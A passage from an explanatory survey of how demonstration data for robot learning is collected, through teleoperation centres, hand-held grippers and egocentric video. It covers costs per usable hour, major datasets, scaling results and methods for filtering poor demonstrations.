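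D-REX, which Brown and colleagues published the same year, doesn't need the human ranking. It first clones the demonstrator's policy, then runs the clone with increasing amounts of random action mixed in. It ranks the runs with more noise lower and learns a reward from that ranking, as T-REX does. The demonstrator can be poor, but the method assumes that the clone is clearly better than random behaviour and gets steadily worse as the noise increases.

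Noisy runs are easy to produce in a simulated game. Noisy helicopter flights would also have to be simulated, because randomly moving the controls in the middle of a flip would destroy the aircraft. But the Stanford group's model was most accurate close to the paths their pilot had flown, and noise would carry the simulated helicopter away from those paths.

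## Robot arms: recording demonstrations by remote control

Almost anyone can learn to make a robot pick up a cup by remote control. At a training centre in Beijing's Shijingshan district, new operators work alone after one or two days of instruction, as Hou reports in *Do androids dream of domestic feats?* (2026). Companies, universities and Chinese local governments have therefore been able to hire demonstrators by the hundred. Recordings are still scarce because each usable hour takes several hours of paid work, and because a robot learns little from another hour in a kitchen already covered by its training data.

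### One recording session

For the DROID project, 50 people at 13 institutions on three continents recorded demonstrations with 18 copies of the same equipment (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024). Each copy has a robot arm with seven joints and a two-jawed gripper, bolted to a height-adjustable desk on wheels. Two stereo cameras stand on tripods beside the arm, and a third is mounted on its wrist. The operator holds the hand controller of a virtual-reality headset, and the gripper follows the movements of the operator's hand.

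1. The operator wheels the desk to a new place, preferably a cluttered one with several things to do.
2. She points the outer cameras at the scene and calibrates them with a printed checkerboard, so that the computer knows where they are.
3. She enters every task that the scene allows. Before each episode, the computer picks one at random, which stops her from always choosing the easiest task or the nearest object.
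4. She performs the task. Fifteen times a second, the computer stores the robot's state and the commands it receives, along with the camera images.
5. She marks the episode as a success or a failure. If the cup has to go back in the cupboard before the next attempt, she puts it there, and that time produces no demonstration.
6. Now and then the computer tells her to nudge the desk, move a camera, change the lighting, or add or remove an object.
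7. After up to 100 episodes, or about 20 minutes of recording, she moves on to another scene.
8. Later, online workers watch each episode and write up to three descriptions of what the robot did.

In twelve months, the project produced 76,000 successful episodes, averaging about 17 seconds each. They total 350 hours, or seven hours per person, though presumably not everyone collected data full-time. Another 16,000 episodes, about one in six of the total, failed.

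Humanoids, robots with roughly human bodies, seem to be much harder to operate. Reuters' *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026) describes a centre in Liuzhou, in southern China, where a novice may need 300 attempts to get one usable movement and an experienced trainer may need 50. The article doesn't define "usable", so the centre may reject movements that DROID would have kept. But a body with two arms and ten fingers can also fail in many more ways than a gripper on a desk.

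### What a usable hour costs

The Hubei Humanoid Robot Innovation Center in Wuhan is one of dozens of Chinese facilities where people operate humanoids all day to record demonstrations. In March 2026, 70 trainers worked eight-hour shifts there with 46 robots and produced about 100 hours of usable data a day, according to Emirates247's *China Bets On 'Data Farms' To Win Humanoid Robot Race* (2026). Each usable hour therefore took

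$$\frac{70 \times 8}{100} = 5.6\ \text{trainer-hours}$$

This leaves out the rows of employees who watch the videos and add a label such as "turn left" or "extend arm" every few seconds. Each robot produced only 2.2 usable hours a day.

Individual trainers report better results. Xinhua's *Robot "teachers" preparing China's humanoids for real-world jobs* (2026) profiles Chen Wenhai, a 23-year-old trainer at the Wuhan centre who makes coffee in a motion-capture suit while a humanoid copies him. About three and a half hours of his eight-hour day yield usable data, and he spends the rest correcting movements and repeating trials. If all 70 trainers did as well, the centre would produce 245 hours a day, but it has only 46 robots. With one trainer per robot for a single shift, the total would be 161 hours. Breakdowns and recordings that reviewers later reject could account for the remaining difference.

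The Shijingshan centre in Beijing appears somewhat more efficient. Its technical director told People's Daily Online (*China's humanoid robot training centers multiply as sector gains momentum*) that one robot can generate about four hours of training data a day, so its 100 robots can generate about 400. Hou counted nearly 200 trainers there. If they also work eight hours a day, each hour of data takes about four trainer-hours. The true figure may be higher, because the director was describing what the robots can generate, and they may usually generate less.

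According to Xinhua's *AI trainers help boost humanoid robotics industry in Wuhan* (2026), the Wuhan centre had 40 trainers by November 2026 and reported producing more than 20,000 pieces of usable data a day. The pieces must be short, because 40 people working eight hours would have an average of only 58 seconds for each one. If the pieces last as long as DROID's episodes, they add up to about 92 hours of data a day, and the centre has kept up its output with far fewer trainers. Outsiders can't tell whether it has without knowing how long the pieces are.

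Corey Chan of the bank HSBC gives the best available estimate of the cost of this kind of training, 500 to 700 yuan an hour, or about $75 to $105. *China will struggle to make money from humanoid robots*, an Economist article reprinted by Hindustan Times, cites his estimate and reports that the coffee robot in Wuhan yields three useful hours in every eight. If Chan meant hours of operation, a useful hour costs between 1,300 and 1,900 yuan, or $200 to $280.

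The robots account for a large part of the cost of recording demonstrations. The Wuhan centre paid the Shanghai company AgiBot 350,000 yuan for each of its humanoids. If a robot lasts three years, works 250 days a year and yields 2.2 usable hours of demonstrations a day, its purchase price alone adds about 210 yuan to the cost of each usable hour.

The same article cites an estimate that a robot will need 100 million hours of training to do a wide variety of daily tasks. At Chan's rate, that would cost 50 to 70 billion yuan, or 130 to 190 billion if only three hours in eight are useful. At 100 hours a day, the Wuhan centre would need 2,700 years. Zhao Xiang, co-founder of a company that makes robot simulation software, told Emirates247 that a breakthrough may take hundreds of millions or even trillions of hours, but his company stands to benefit if real recording looks hopeless.

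### Who pays for the centres

China had 64 such centres in operation at the end of April 2026, and at least 90 including those planned or under construction, according to figures from the consultancy Interact Analysis in The Business Times' *From folding clothes to factory work*. The Economist's article cites the same consultancy for a lower figure of 53 in operation. About four-fifths have state backing. The Shijingshan centre, for example, is two-thirds state-owned, and its owners plan to invest 700 million yuan in it.

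If 64 centres each matched Wuhan's 100 hours a day for 250 working days a year, they would record about 180 years of robot operation each year. At that rate, closing Goldberg's 100,000-year gap would take about 550 years.

However, the growth of the centres is poor evidence of the recordings' value, because the centres are also customers for robot makers. Analysts at Bernstein Research estimated that data collection accounted for about a fifth of China's humanoid shipments in 2025. In the first half of 2026, the share may have been as high as 70%. A local government that opens a centre can keep up demand for robots made in its area.

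The price private buyers will pay is better evidence, and so far it is low. The Liuzhou centre wants to sell its data to factories, but three of its staff told Reuters that it depends on subsidies and has no clear path to profit, because it is expensive to run and the data sells cheaply. One reason for the low price may be that a recording is worth most to people who own the same model of robot.

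### The datasets

The largest datasets have grown by about a factor of ten in hours since DROID. The table lists the main ones.

| Dataset | Size | Robots, places and tasks |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1 (2022) | 130,000 episodes | 13 robots, office kitchens, over 700 instructions, 17 months |
| Open X-Embodiment (2023) | 1.4 million episodes | pooled from many laboratories and robot types, 311 scenes |
| DROID (2024) | 76,000 episodes, 350 hours | 18 arms, 564 scenes in 52 buildings, 12 months |
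| Training data for π0 (2024) | about 10,000 hours | 7 robot types, 68 tasks, private |
| AgiBot World (2025) | about 3,000 hours | a two-armed robot costing $30,000, about 200 tasks |
| ABC-130K (2026) | 134,806 episodes, 3,553 hours | a two-armed station costing $8,000, 195 tasks |

Google collected the first of these sets to train RT-1, a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs arm movements three times a second. *RT-1* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes a "robot classroom", an early version of the rooms in Wuhan, built to resemble two of Google's office kitchens. The policy was trained only on successful episodes. It carried out the instructions in its training data 97% of the time and handled new instructions, clutter and backgrounds better than earlier systems.

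Open X-Embodiment has the most episodes because it combines other groups' datasets, including some in which a program rather than a person moved the robot. π0 is a policy from Physical Intelligence, Levine's company. Its 10,000 hours of data amount to a little over a year of continuous recording, about the size of the largest dataset in Goldberg's comparison.

Episode counts are a poor way to compare these datasets. ABC-130K has less than twice as many episodes as DROID but ten times as many hours, because its episodes average 95 seconds and include long jobs such as folding boxes. Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, presented it as the largest open teleoperation dataset, and the newsletter Understanding AI still described it that way in September. A corpus in *MM-ABC* (2026), from the same month, has 5,166 hours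 after cleaning, but it combines data from 12 datasets and 17 kinds of robot.

At its March rate, the Wuhan centre would need 36 days to record as many hours as ABC-130K contains. A government or a rich company can therefore buy hours of demonstrations, and what robots learn from them matters more than how many there are.

### New kitchens count for more than repetitions

In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effects of the number of places, objects and demonstrations, which usually increase together. They recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations of tasks such as pouring water and putting a computer mouse in its place, using hand-held grippers instead of a teleoperated arm. They then trained policies on different subsets and ran more than 15,000 trials on a real robot, in places and with objects that were not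 in the training data.

Let $S$ be a policy's score as a share of the maximum, and let $X$ be the number of places, objects, or pairs of a place and an object in its training data. The shortfall roughly followed a power law,

$$1 - S = \beta X^{\alpha}$$

with $\alpha$ negative. Suppose for illustration that $\alpha$ is −0.5 and that a policy trained in 4 kitchens falls 40% short of the maximum. Training in 16 kitchens would reduce the shortfall to 20%, and training in 64 would reduce it to 10%. Each halving takes four times as many kitchens.

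Lin and colleagues found no clear power law when they added demonstrations without adding places or objects. Performance rose at first, then levelled off at around 50 demonstrations for each place-object pair. For a fixed amount of effort on these tasks, the best approach was therefore to visit as many places as possible, use a different object in each, and record about 50 demonstrations there. Working this way, four people collected enough data in one afternoon to train policies for two tasks that succeeded about 90% of the time in new places.

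The curve is fitted to only six points. Lin and colleagues considered adding a floor to it, as the Waymo researchers did for driving, but decided that six points were too few to justify another parameter. The curve therefore can't show whether the shortfall would keep shrinking with more kitchens or level off above zero.

This result makes some of the work in the Chinese centres look wasteful. At the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics, operators wash fruit with a robot arm 500 times to produce 500 entries, according to FreshPlaza's *Chinese robotics data centre uses fruit washing tasks to train AI models*. If washing fruit is about as difficult as the tasks that Lin and colleagues studied, the last 450 repetitions would have been more useful if they had been spread across nine other sinks. The trainers in Shijingshan add some of the missing variety by changing the lighting, putting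 obstacles in front of a cup and varying what is in it. Repetition in one place makes more sense for a factory, where the robot will only work at one bench.

DROID was designed for variety. Its demonstrations were recorded in 564 scenes, compared with 311 in all of Open X-Embodiment. In tests on six tasks in four locations, policies trained with DROID did 20% better on average than those trained with existing large datasets.

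### What a larger dataset adds

Variety across tasks seems to help too, though the evidence doesn't separate it from quantity. Allshire and colleagues trained three policies for each of four delicate jobs: pulling a credit card from a wallet, sorting Lego bricks, capping a pen and unscrewing a bottle. One policy learned only from demonstrations of that job. The other two first trained on many tasks (pretraining), one using ABC-130K and the other a private collection of 7,000 hours, and then continued with the same demonstrations of the job. In all four jobs, the policy with more pretraining did better. But the two collections differ in content as well as size, so the extra 3,500 hours may have helped mainly because they showed different things.

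Pretraining can also reduce the number of demonstrations a robot needs to learn each new skill. Ren Guanghui, a researcher at AgiBot, told China Daily (2025) that teaching a robot to pour water used to take more than 10,000 high-quality samples and that the company's pretrained model would cut this to 1,000. He was promoting the model, and both numbers are far above the 50 demonstrations per place that Lin and colleagues found enough for a similar task.

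The design of the network can matter more than doubling the data would. Allshire and colleagues trained six designs on their 7,000 hours of data and tested each one 50 times on three tasks. The table shows how often the best and worst designs completed each task.

| Task | Best design | Worst design |
|---|---|---|
| Throw plastic bottles into a bin | 73.5% | 0% |
| Load plates into a dish rack | 34.7% | 0% |
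| Turn mugs the right way up | 2% | 0% |

The same design did worst in every row. It connected a pretrained vision-language model to the part that chooses movements in the same way as several other robot systems. Someone who tested only that design might have concluded that 7,000 hours were not enough to teach a robot to throw away bottles.

Even the best policy for the mugs completed the task in only one of 50 trials, although it got about a third of the way through on average. Nobody yet knows how many more hours of demonstrations would fix this. Allshire and colleagues list how performance depends on the amount of data among the open questions for behaviour cloning.

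### When to throw demonstrations away

Hiring hundreds of operators creates the problem that Sammut's group had with three pilots, because people do the same task differently, and some do it badly. In 2021, Ajay Mandlekar and colleagues tested how this affects learning in simulation, using the robomimic benchmark. For each task, one proficient operator recorded 200 demonstrations, and six operators of mixed skill together recorded 300. Policies trained on the larger, mixed set usually did worse.

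The Wuhan centre discards more than half of the demonstrations its trainers record, mostly because they contain errors that the engineers don't want a robot to learn. Bad demonstrations are harder to find when every episode ends in success. CUPID, a method that Christopher Agia and colleagues proposed in 2025, scores each demonstration by its effect on the robot's behaviour. They train a policy, run it several times and note which runs succeed, then estimate how each demonstration changed the probability of the actions in those runs. A demonstration is helpful if it made the actions in successful runs more likely and those in failed runs less likely. On the robomimic benchmark, policies trained on less than a third of the data, chosen this way, matched the best published results.

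CUPID needs runs on a robot, which take time. DataMIL, from the same year, avoids most of these runs by estimating which recordings in a large collection would reduce a policy's prediction error on a few demonstrations of the developer's chosen task, and keeping only those. The drawback is that prediction error can be a poor measure of success, as ChauffeurNet showed for driving.

Another approach tries to work out who is skilled without watching any robot. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, assume that each operator $i$ acts optimally some fraction $\alpha_i$ of the time and acts according to a worse policy the rest of the time. Nobody knows these fractions or which actions were the good ones. The operators' recordings then follow the mixture

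$$\rho_i(s,a) = \alpha_i\,\rho^{*}(s,a) + (1-\alpha_i)\,\rho^{\text{sub}}(s,a)$$

where $\rho^{*}$ describes how often the optimal policy meets situation $s$ and takes action $a$, and $\rho^{\text{sub}}$ does the same for the worse policy.

Suppose two operators record equal amounts, Anna with $\alpha = 0.8$ and Ben with $\alpha = 0.2$. An action that only the optimal policy would take in a given situation turns up four times as often in Anna's recordings as in Ben's. If only the worse policy would take it, the ratio reverses. So a network that learns to guess which operator produced an action also learns something about whether the action was good.

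The method alternates between scoring actions and estimating each operator's skill. Given a guess at everyone's skill, it trains the network to identify the operator and converts its output into a score for each action. It then sets each operator's skill to the share of their actions that score well, and repeats. The scores would fit the recordings equally well if all the good actions were labelled bad and all the bad ones good, so the researchers ask an expert to judge at least one action. Finally, the method trains a policy by trial and error, using the scores as the reward and updating them as training continues.

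In simulated control tasks, this method did about as well as methods trained only on the optimal part of the data, even when no operator acted optimally more than 15% of the time. It needs operators with different levels of skill, because two equally skilled people would provide no contrast. It also assumes there is one good way to do the task. If Anna and Ben both fold shirts competently, but Anna starts with the sleeves and Ben starts by folding the shirt in half, the network can tell them apart by style, and the method may mistake one style for incompetence.

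These results suggest that discarding demonstrations helps when they contain mistakes or contradict the others, provided the remaining ones still cover the same situations. Discarding the clumsiest operator's demonstrations can do harm if they are the only ones that show how to recover from a mistake, such as catching a cup after nearly dropping it.

### Keeping the data and adding corrections

Developers can sometimes keep recordings from operators with different habits without making the policy average those habits. ABC-130K identifies the operator of each episode by an anonymous number. Allshire and colleagues gave the policy this number as an extra input during training, which let them choose an operator's style when they ran it. The policy can still learn what the operators' habits have in common from all the recordings.

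The pretrained policy never managed to fold a box, so Allshire and colleagues recorded ten extra hours of demonstrations in which operators followed a strict procedure and all folded the box in much the same way. After further training on these recordings, the policy still reached only 24%. It seemed to have learned the order of the steps but couldn't make the small adjustments needed when a flap didn't go where it should.

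Recording more complete demonstrations for every delicate task would cost too much, so the researchers used a form of DAgger instead. The policy folded the box by itself until it got into difficulty, and then an operator took over and finished the job. The operator's movements controlled the robot, which avoided the awkwardness of steering a car that doesn't respond. Each round took 60 to 90 minutes. Corrections fell from about 30% of the first round to about 15% of the second.

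In training, 80% of the examples came from earlier data, 10% from the new corrections and 10% from the rest of the new episodes. Each minute of correction therefore counted 2.3 times as much as a minute of the policy's own work in the first round, and 5.7 times as much in the second. Training on the corrections alone worked less well. The robot had stood inside a cage for the original recordings but not for the corrections, and the policy could pick up on this irrelevant difference. The corrections were crucial to good results, and they took a few hours of recording, less than 0.1% of the size of ABC-130K.

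Complete failures, such as dropping a cup, can be useful too, but behaviour cloning can't use them as they are because it would learn to repeat them. Staff at the Shijingshan centre keep the recording when a cup falls. Wang Qiang, the centre's technical director for training, told Hou that robots must learn what is wrong as well as what is right. Learning from a failure requires a label that marks the episode as one and a method that can use it, such as T-REX. The DROID release includes its 16,000 failures with such labels, but the dataset's official size excludes them.

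### Should robots go to work first?

Corrections cost least when the robot is already doing useful work. Goldberg wants engineers to make robots useful with conventional methods, such as measured geometry, models of motion and planned paths, and then collect data while the robots work for paying customers. Others in the debate published by *Science Robotics* in 2025 expected large-scale data collection to be enough.

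Goldberg's main example is Ambi Robotics, which has data from 22 robot-years of package sorting. If a robot-year means continuous operation, that is about 193,000 hours, 54 times the size of ABC-130K. Collecting that many hours at HSBC's rate for Chinese training centres would have cost 96 to 135 million yuan, or roughly $14 to $20 million. Ambi collected the data while its robots did work that customers paid for.

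These hours differ from teleoperated ones in covering an enormous range of objects, which Lin and colleagues found valuable, but only one task. The recorded actions also came from Ambi's own software rather than a human demonstrator, so a policy that simply copied them would learn to do what the software already does. To improve on the software, a developer has to use the record of which grasps succeeded and which failed, as reward learning does.

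Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild, described the main difficulty to Understanding AI as a "chicken-and-egg problem". Nobody will deploy a robot until it can do useful work, and teaching it to do so probably takes a lot of data. Companies therefore need a way to collect data at scale before their robots can earn anything. Engineers can solve this problem for package sorting with conventional methods because they can specify the job precisely. Nobody has managed to program a robot that way to tidy an arbitrary kitchen, and demonstrations are most needed for that kind of work.

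Evidence from China so far supports Pathak. Zhu Kai, who manages the Shijingshan centre, told The Standard that fewer than 5% of the humanoids that China shipped in the first half of 2026 could do practical tasks on a production line, and he blamed a lack of good real-world data. He sells such data, so he has an interest in this explanation, but there are other reports of the robots' limits. Xinhua's *Out of the robot classroom* (2026) reports that four of the first 30 robots at a robot school in Hangzhou had jobs after more than two months of training. One guides visitors round a museum, one gives tours of the school, one inspects a Nestlé workshop and one plays the piano. These jobs will produce very few recordings of household tasks such as folding laundry or loading dishwashers.

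Yet even a small share of these robots could record many hours of work. Zhu put the half-year shipments at 23,000, and 5% of that is 1,150 robots. If they worked eight hours a day for 250 days a year, they would record 2.3 million hours annually, about 90 times what the Wuhan centre would record at its March rate. Most of those hours would be repetitive factory work, but they would come from many factories.

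Remote control can get round the chicken-and-egg problem, because a robot with a human operator can be useful before it has learned anything. The American company 1X wants to put robots in homes, with people partly controlling them from a distance while the robots learn. Every intervention would be a demonstration in a real home, made when the policy needed help. At first, the operator would cost at least as much as a cleaner. If the robot needed help 15% of the time, as in the second round of box folding, one operator could in principle look after six robots, as long as no two needed help at once. Customers would also have to let a stranger see inside their homes through the robot's cameras.

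## People as demonstrators without a robot: hand-held grippers, gloves and head cameras

A teleoperator needs a robot only to record her movements in a form that a robot can repeat. If a cheaper device can record them in that form, she can demonstrate in any kitchen she is allowed to use, and nobody has to buy, transport or repair a robot for the recording.

### A gripper with a camera on it

*Universal Manipulation Interface* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes such a device, called UMI. The user holds a 3D-printed gripper and pulls a trigger to close its two soft fingers. A GoPro camera on the gripper is the only sensor. The device weighs 780 grams, and its parts cost $371, including $298 for the camera and its accessories.

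The robot later has the same kind of fingers and a GoPro mounted in the same place, so the images the policy receives in use nearly match those it was trained on. Software recovers the action labels from the file the camera records.

1. Before demonstrating, the user slowly moves the gripper around the scene, and the software builds a map from the video.
2. She performs the task. The software finds the gripper's position and angle in each frame by matching the picture to the map, and relies on the GoPro's built-in motion sensors when the picture blurs.
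3. It reads the gap between the fingers from printed markers on them.
4. It discards demonstrations that the intended robot couldn't follow, for example because its arm is too short.

The policy learns to predict the gripper's next few positions relative to where the gripper is now, such as ten centimetres forward and turned 20 degrees. In a test of placing an espresso cup on a saucer with the handle facing left, this policy succeeded in all 20 attempts. A version that measured positions from the robot's base succeeded in five, probably because calibration errors shifted its movements.

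Timing also needs correcting, because a hand-held recording has no delay between picture and movement, whereas a robot's camera, computer and motors all lag. Chi and colleagues measured each delay and had the computer send its commands early. When the robot had to throw objects into bins, it succeeded 87.5% of the time with this correction and 57.5% without it.

With UMI, a demonstrator recorded the cup task more than three times as fast as by teleoperation with a 3D mouse, but at about half the speed of a bare hand. Three people then recorded 1,400 demonstrations in 30 homes, offices, restaurants and outdoor places. This took 12 person-hours, or about 31 seconds per demonstration. The resulting policy, trained without any demonstrations on a robot, succeeded in 43 of 60 attempts in two places it had never seen. A policy trained only on laboratory recordings, also made without a robot, never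 succeeded there.

### What the gripper leaves out

The soft fingers bend when the user squeezes, so the gap between them gives some indication of how hard she is gripping. But *TacUMI* (2026) points out that a device relying on vision alone can't capture touch or the forces between the gripper and its surroundings. If she pushes a plug into a socket, the recording shows the plug moving and then stopping, but not how hard she pushed. *YUBI* (2026) explains that the pistol-shaped handle also dulls her own sense of contact and makes fine movements difficult, because it keeps her fingers away from the point where the gripper pinches.

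UMI's position estimates were off by 6.1 millimetres on average, while Goldberg allows an error of less than one millimetre for handling a glass of water. Measuring each movement from the gripper's current position reduces the harm, because a constant error cancels out. *TouchGuide* (2026) still describes the tracking as too inaccurate for delicate work by touch, and says it can fail where the camera sees few distinctive features. Chi and colleagues give the example of a room with pure white walls.

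Newer devices add some of the missing sensors. The one in *TacUMI* records touch, force and twisting force, and has a separate tracker for its position. It still has a gripper instead of a hand, so people can't use it to demonstrate what five fingers do.

### From a film of a hand to a robot's joints

To learn from bare-handed demonstrations, researchers use egocentric video, which is filmed by a camera worn by the person doing the task. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA project, estimated the action labels for such video.

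1. A head camera films 30 frames a second. Software works out how the camera moved through the room. Call the camera's position and orientation at moment $t$ $T^t$.
2. Another program estimates the position and orientation of 21 points on the hand relative to the camera. Call the wrist's $H^t$.
3. Combining them gives the wrist's position and orientation in the room, $W^t = T^t H^t$. If the woman turns her head while her hand stays still, the hand moves across the picture, but the change in $T^t$ cancels the change in $H^t$.
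4. The action label for the arm is the wrist's movement since the start of a short sequence, $\Delta W^t = (W^0)^{-1}W^t$.
5. For the fingers, a program searches for the joint angles that bring a robot hand closest to the shape of the human one without exceeding what its joints can do. This step is known as retargeting. The robot hand in *EgoScale* has 22 joints to control.

Errors can enter at each step. If the estimate of the head's direction drifts by one degree during a movement, a wrist half a metre away appears to move an extra nine millimetres. A small hand is also hard to distinguish from a larger one further away using a single camera. If the program overestimates the hand's size by 5%, it also overestimates its distance by 5%, or 2.5 centimetres at half a metre. When a mug hides the fingers, the program has to infer their positions. Retargeting adds another error, because a pose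 in which human fingers pinch a playing card may leave a gap between robot fingers of a different length.

Better sensors reduce some of these errors. For *EgoDex*, Hoque, Huang and colleagues (2025) recorded 829 hours of 194 tabletop tasks with Apple's Vision Pro headset, whose calibrated cameras track every joint of each hand as it records. Gloves with sensors can measure finger positions even when an object hides the fingers. Zheng and colleagues used gloves and wrist trackers for a smaller part of their data.

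They also tested how much the finger labels matter. Policies trained only on wrist movements often gripped tools too weakly or closed the hand too early. When the labels were fingertip positions, small errors sometimes produced implausible joint angles and unstable grasps. Joint-angle labels gave the most consistent results across tasks.

### A hundred years of recordings, by the companies' count

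Companies could expand collection quickly because they had no robots to buy. In Chen's *Take Ten-Thousand*, an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, a Beijing researcher credits the American company Generalist AI with collecting over 250,000 hours in six months, using 1,000 workers with devices attached to their hands. That is plausible, since it works out to 250 hours per worker, or about two hours per working day. The company's own figures are higher. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* claims 270,000 hours, and the later *GEN-1* claims half a million. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, from the Chinese company Xiaomi Robotics, claims more than 100,000 hours from UMI devices.

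In April 2026, Micro1, a Californian data company, had about 4,000 people in 71 countries filming their chores with head-mounted cameras, according to Yang's CNN report *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*. They sent in more than 160,000 hours of video a month, or about 40 hours each.

Two companies each claim more than a million hours of data. Maniformer, a Shanghai company whose chief executive is also a partner at the robot maker AgiBot, announced its total in September 2026 (City News Service, *Shanghai's Maniformer Surpasses 1 Million Hours of Physical AI Data*). It said it had delivered more than 20,000 recording devices, which would average about 50 hours per device. Dyna Robotics (2026), an American company, said in August that it had trained a model on over a million hours of human video, or 170 years of waking experience (assuming 16 waking hours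 a day).

| Company | Hours claimed | Years of continuous recording |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi | over 100,000 | 11 |
| Micro1 | over 160,000 a month | 18 a month |
| Generalist AI, first report | over 250,000 | 29 |
| Generalist AI, latest claim | 500,000 | 57 |
| Maniformer | over 1 million | 114 |
| Dyna Robotics | over 1 million | 114 |

Outsiders can't easily check most of these totals, but one large collection is public. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) lists Egocentric-100K, which the company Build AI recorded with head-mounted cameras on 14,228 factory workers. It holds 100,405 hours, about 28 times as much as ABC-130K, the largest open teleoperation dataset from a single project.

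Micro1's vice president of robotics data, Arian Sadeghi, told Yang that robots need "probably billions of hours". One billion hours is 114,000 years, close to Goldberg's estimate for the text and images used to train current models. At its April rate, Micro1 would need about 520 years to record one billion hours. Sadeghi sells this kind of video, so he has a commercial interest in a high estimate.

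### The price of a usable hour

An unnamed industry expert told Chen that recording an hour of raw video costs about 100 yuan ($15) and producing a usable hour costs 500 to 700 yuan. Ravi Rajalingam, founder of the data company Objectways, found that only about half the footage his contractors submitted was usable. At that rate, discarding bad footage would raise the cost of a usable hour to only 200 yuan. Labelling, processing and stricter selection would have to account for the other 300 to 500 yuan.

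Selection can be much stricter than Rajalingam's. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) started with about 18,000 hours of egocentric video and kept about 1,850. If the raw video had cost 100 yuan an hour, each hour kept would have cost nearly 1,000 yuan before labelling.

A usable hour of video costs about as much as an hour of teleoperation, which HSBC also estimates at 500 to 700 yuan. Leaving out the robot might therefore save nothing, or about 60% if HSBC's figure covers all hours of operation and not just the useful ones. The comparison is rough because one source is anonymous and the two may define "usable" differently. But it suggests that much of the money saved on robots is spent on making the video usable.

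### Squeezing toothpaste for a living

Micro1 sends its contractors headgear, filming instructions and a list of chores such as cooking, gardening and looking after pets. The contractors have to vary the chores and submit at least ten hours of video a week. Pay in the industry ranges from $5 to $20 an hour, depending on the region. Rajalingam told Yang that a worker in the United States can earn up to three times as much as one in Vietnam or India. Some customers pay extra for video from American homes because they expect to sell robots there first, and kitchens and brooms differ between countries.

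A writer for Guyu Lab, a nonfiction platform run by Tencent News, took a more tightly controlled job. More than twenty people sat in a room in China with electrodes on their fingers and forearms, copying movements from a screen. The equipment recorded muscle activity and finger pressure, which video can't show. One day's quota included squeezing a toothpaste tube 240 times, lifting a water bottle 1,200 times and putting a pen into a cup 600 times. The prescribed movements differed from how people handle toothpaste at home. The writer had to pick up the tube with three fingers, move it sideways, tilt it to 45 degrees and squeeze moderately.

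A valid record was two minutes of one movement with a signal-quality score of at least 90. Workers earned 180 yuan (about $27) for 155 records, which is just over five hours of recording at about 35 yuan an hour.

After three or four hours the writer's shoulders ached and their movements got sloppy. An electrode pad slipped off the thumb, but the software still rated the signal as good. The writer then started lifting the bottle a centimetre and putting it back down. A student at the next desk did one repetition where the video asked for two, and carried on after a sensor had fallen off his finger. He also uploaded records that had scored below 90, and stayed in the top three on the office leaderboard. He assumed AI would work out which data was correct.

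A policy trained on these records would learn to lift bottles by only a centimetre. Paying people per record rewards this kind of cheating, and a quality check that measures only the signal won't catch it. Video would make the cheating easier to catch if someone reviewed it.

Head cameras also create a privacy problem in people's homes, because they record the letters on the table, the computer screen and anyone else in the room, including people who never agreed to it. Ma and colleagues include a privacy review among the steps for preparing egocentric video, and treat this preparation as computation that only has to be done once. Software can blur faces, but blurring the rest of a kitchen would remove some of the variety that the buyer is paying for.

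### EgoScale: 20,854 hours of hands

Zheng and colleagues tested whether large amounts of such video help a robot with five-fingered hands. Their 20,854 hours of video covered 9,869 scenes and 6,015 tasks in places such as homes, shops and factories. They trained the robot's policy in three stages.

1. The network learned to predict people's wrist and finger movements from the video.
2. It then trained on 344 tabletop tasks that both people and the robot had performed, with matching cameras. This part comprised about 50 hours of human recordings and four hours of teleoperation.
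3. Finally, it trained on teleoperated demonstrations of the task to be tested. There were 20 demonstrations for rolling up a shirt and 100 for each of the others: sorting cards, moving fruit with tongs, unscrewing bottle caps and transferring liquid with a syringe.

The full procedure raised the average success rate by 54% over a network that skipped the first two stages. On most tasks, a network that skipped only the second stage did better than one that skipped only the human video.

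To measure the effect of quantity, the researchers left out the second stage and varied the amount of video. The robot's average score for completing the tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours to 0.71 with 20,000. The error in predicting human movements fell along a curve that they give as

$$L = 0.024 - 0.003\ln D$$

where $D$ is the number of hours. As printed, the formula can't be right, because the error would fall below zero at about 3,000 hours, and a squared error can't be negative. It makes sense if $D$ counts thousands of hours. The error is then 0.024 at 1,000 hours and 0.015 at 20,000.

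Even then the curve reaches zero at about 3 million hours, so it has to flatten before that. The 3 million figure is approximate because the published coefficients are rounded. Zheng and colleagues saw no flattening up to 20,000 hours, but they had only five data points and made no predictions beyond them. The Chinese retailer JD.com aims to collect 10 million hours by 2028, according to Chen, which may be enough to show where the curve flattens.

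The policy folded a shirt successfully 88% of the time after training on only one robot demonstration of the task and 100 human demonstrations filmed to match the robot's view. (Chen's essay presents the 88% as an increase in the chance of success.) The second stage had also already included other kinds of folding. With one robot demonstration and 100 human ones per bottle, the policy succeeded at unscrewing water bottles 55% of the time. Without either the large video collection or the second stage, the method failed.

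### HumanScale: video against robot data

*EgoScale* compared pretraining on human video mainly with no pretraining, so it couldn't show whether the same number of robot hours would have worked better. Ma and colleagues tested this by pretraining one network on 5,000 hours of egocentric video and an identical one on 5,000 hours of teleoperated data from various robots. They then trained both on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations, 100 for each of 15 tasks, and measured how well the networks predicted a robot's movements in new recordings of those tasks and in recordings of 25 others.

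| Pretraining | Error on the 15 tasks | Error on 25 new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 hours of human video | 0.0067 | 0.0204 |
| 5,000 hours of robot data | 0.0071 | 0.0254 |

Human video reduced the error on new tasks by 20% compared with robot data. Adding more robot data barely changed that error, which stayed near 0.025.

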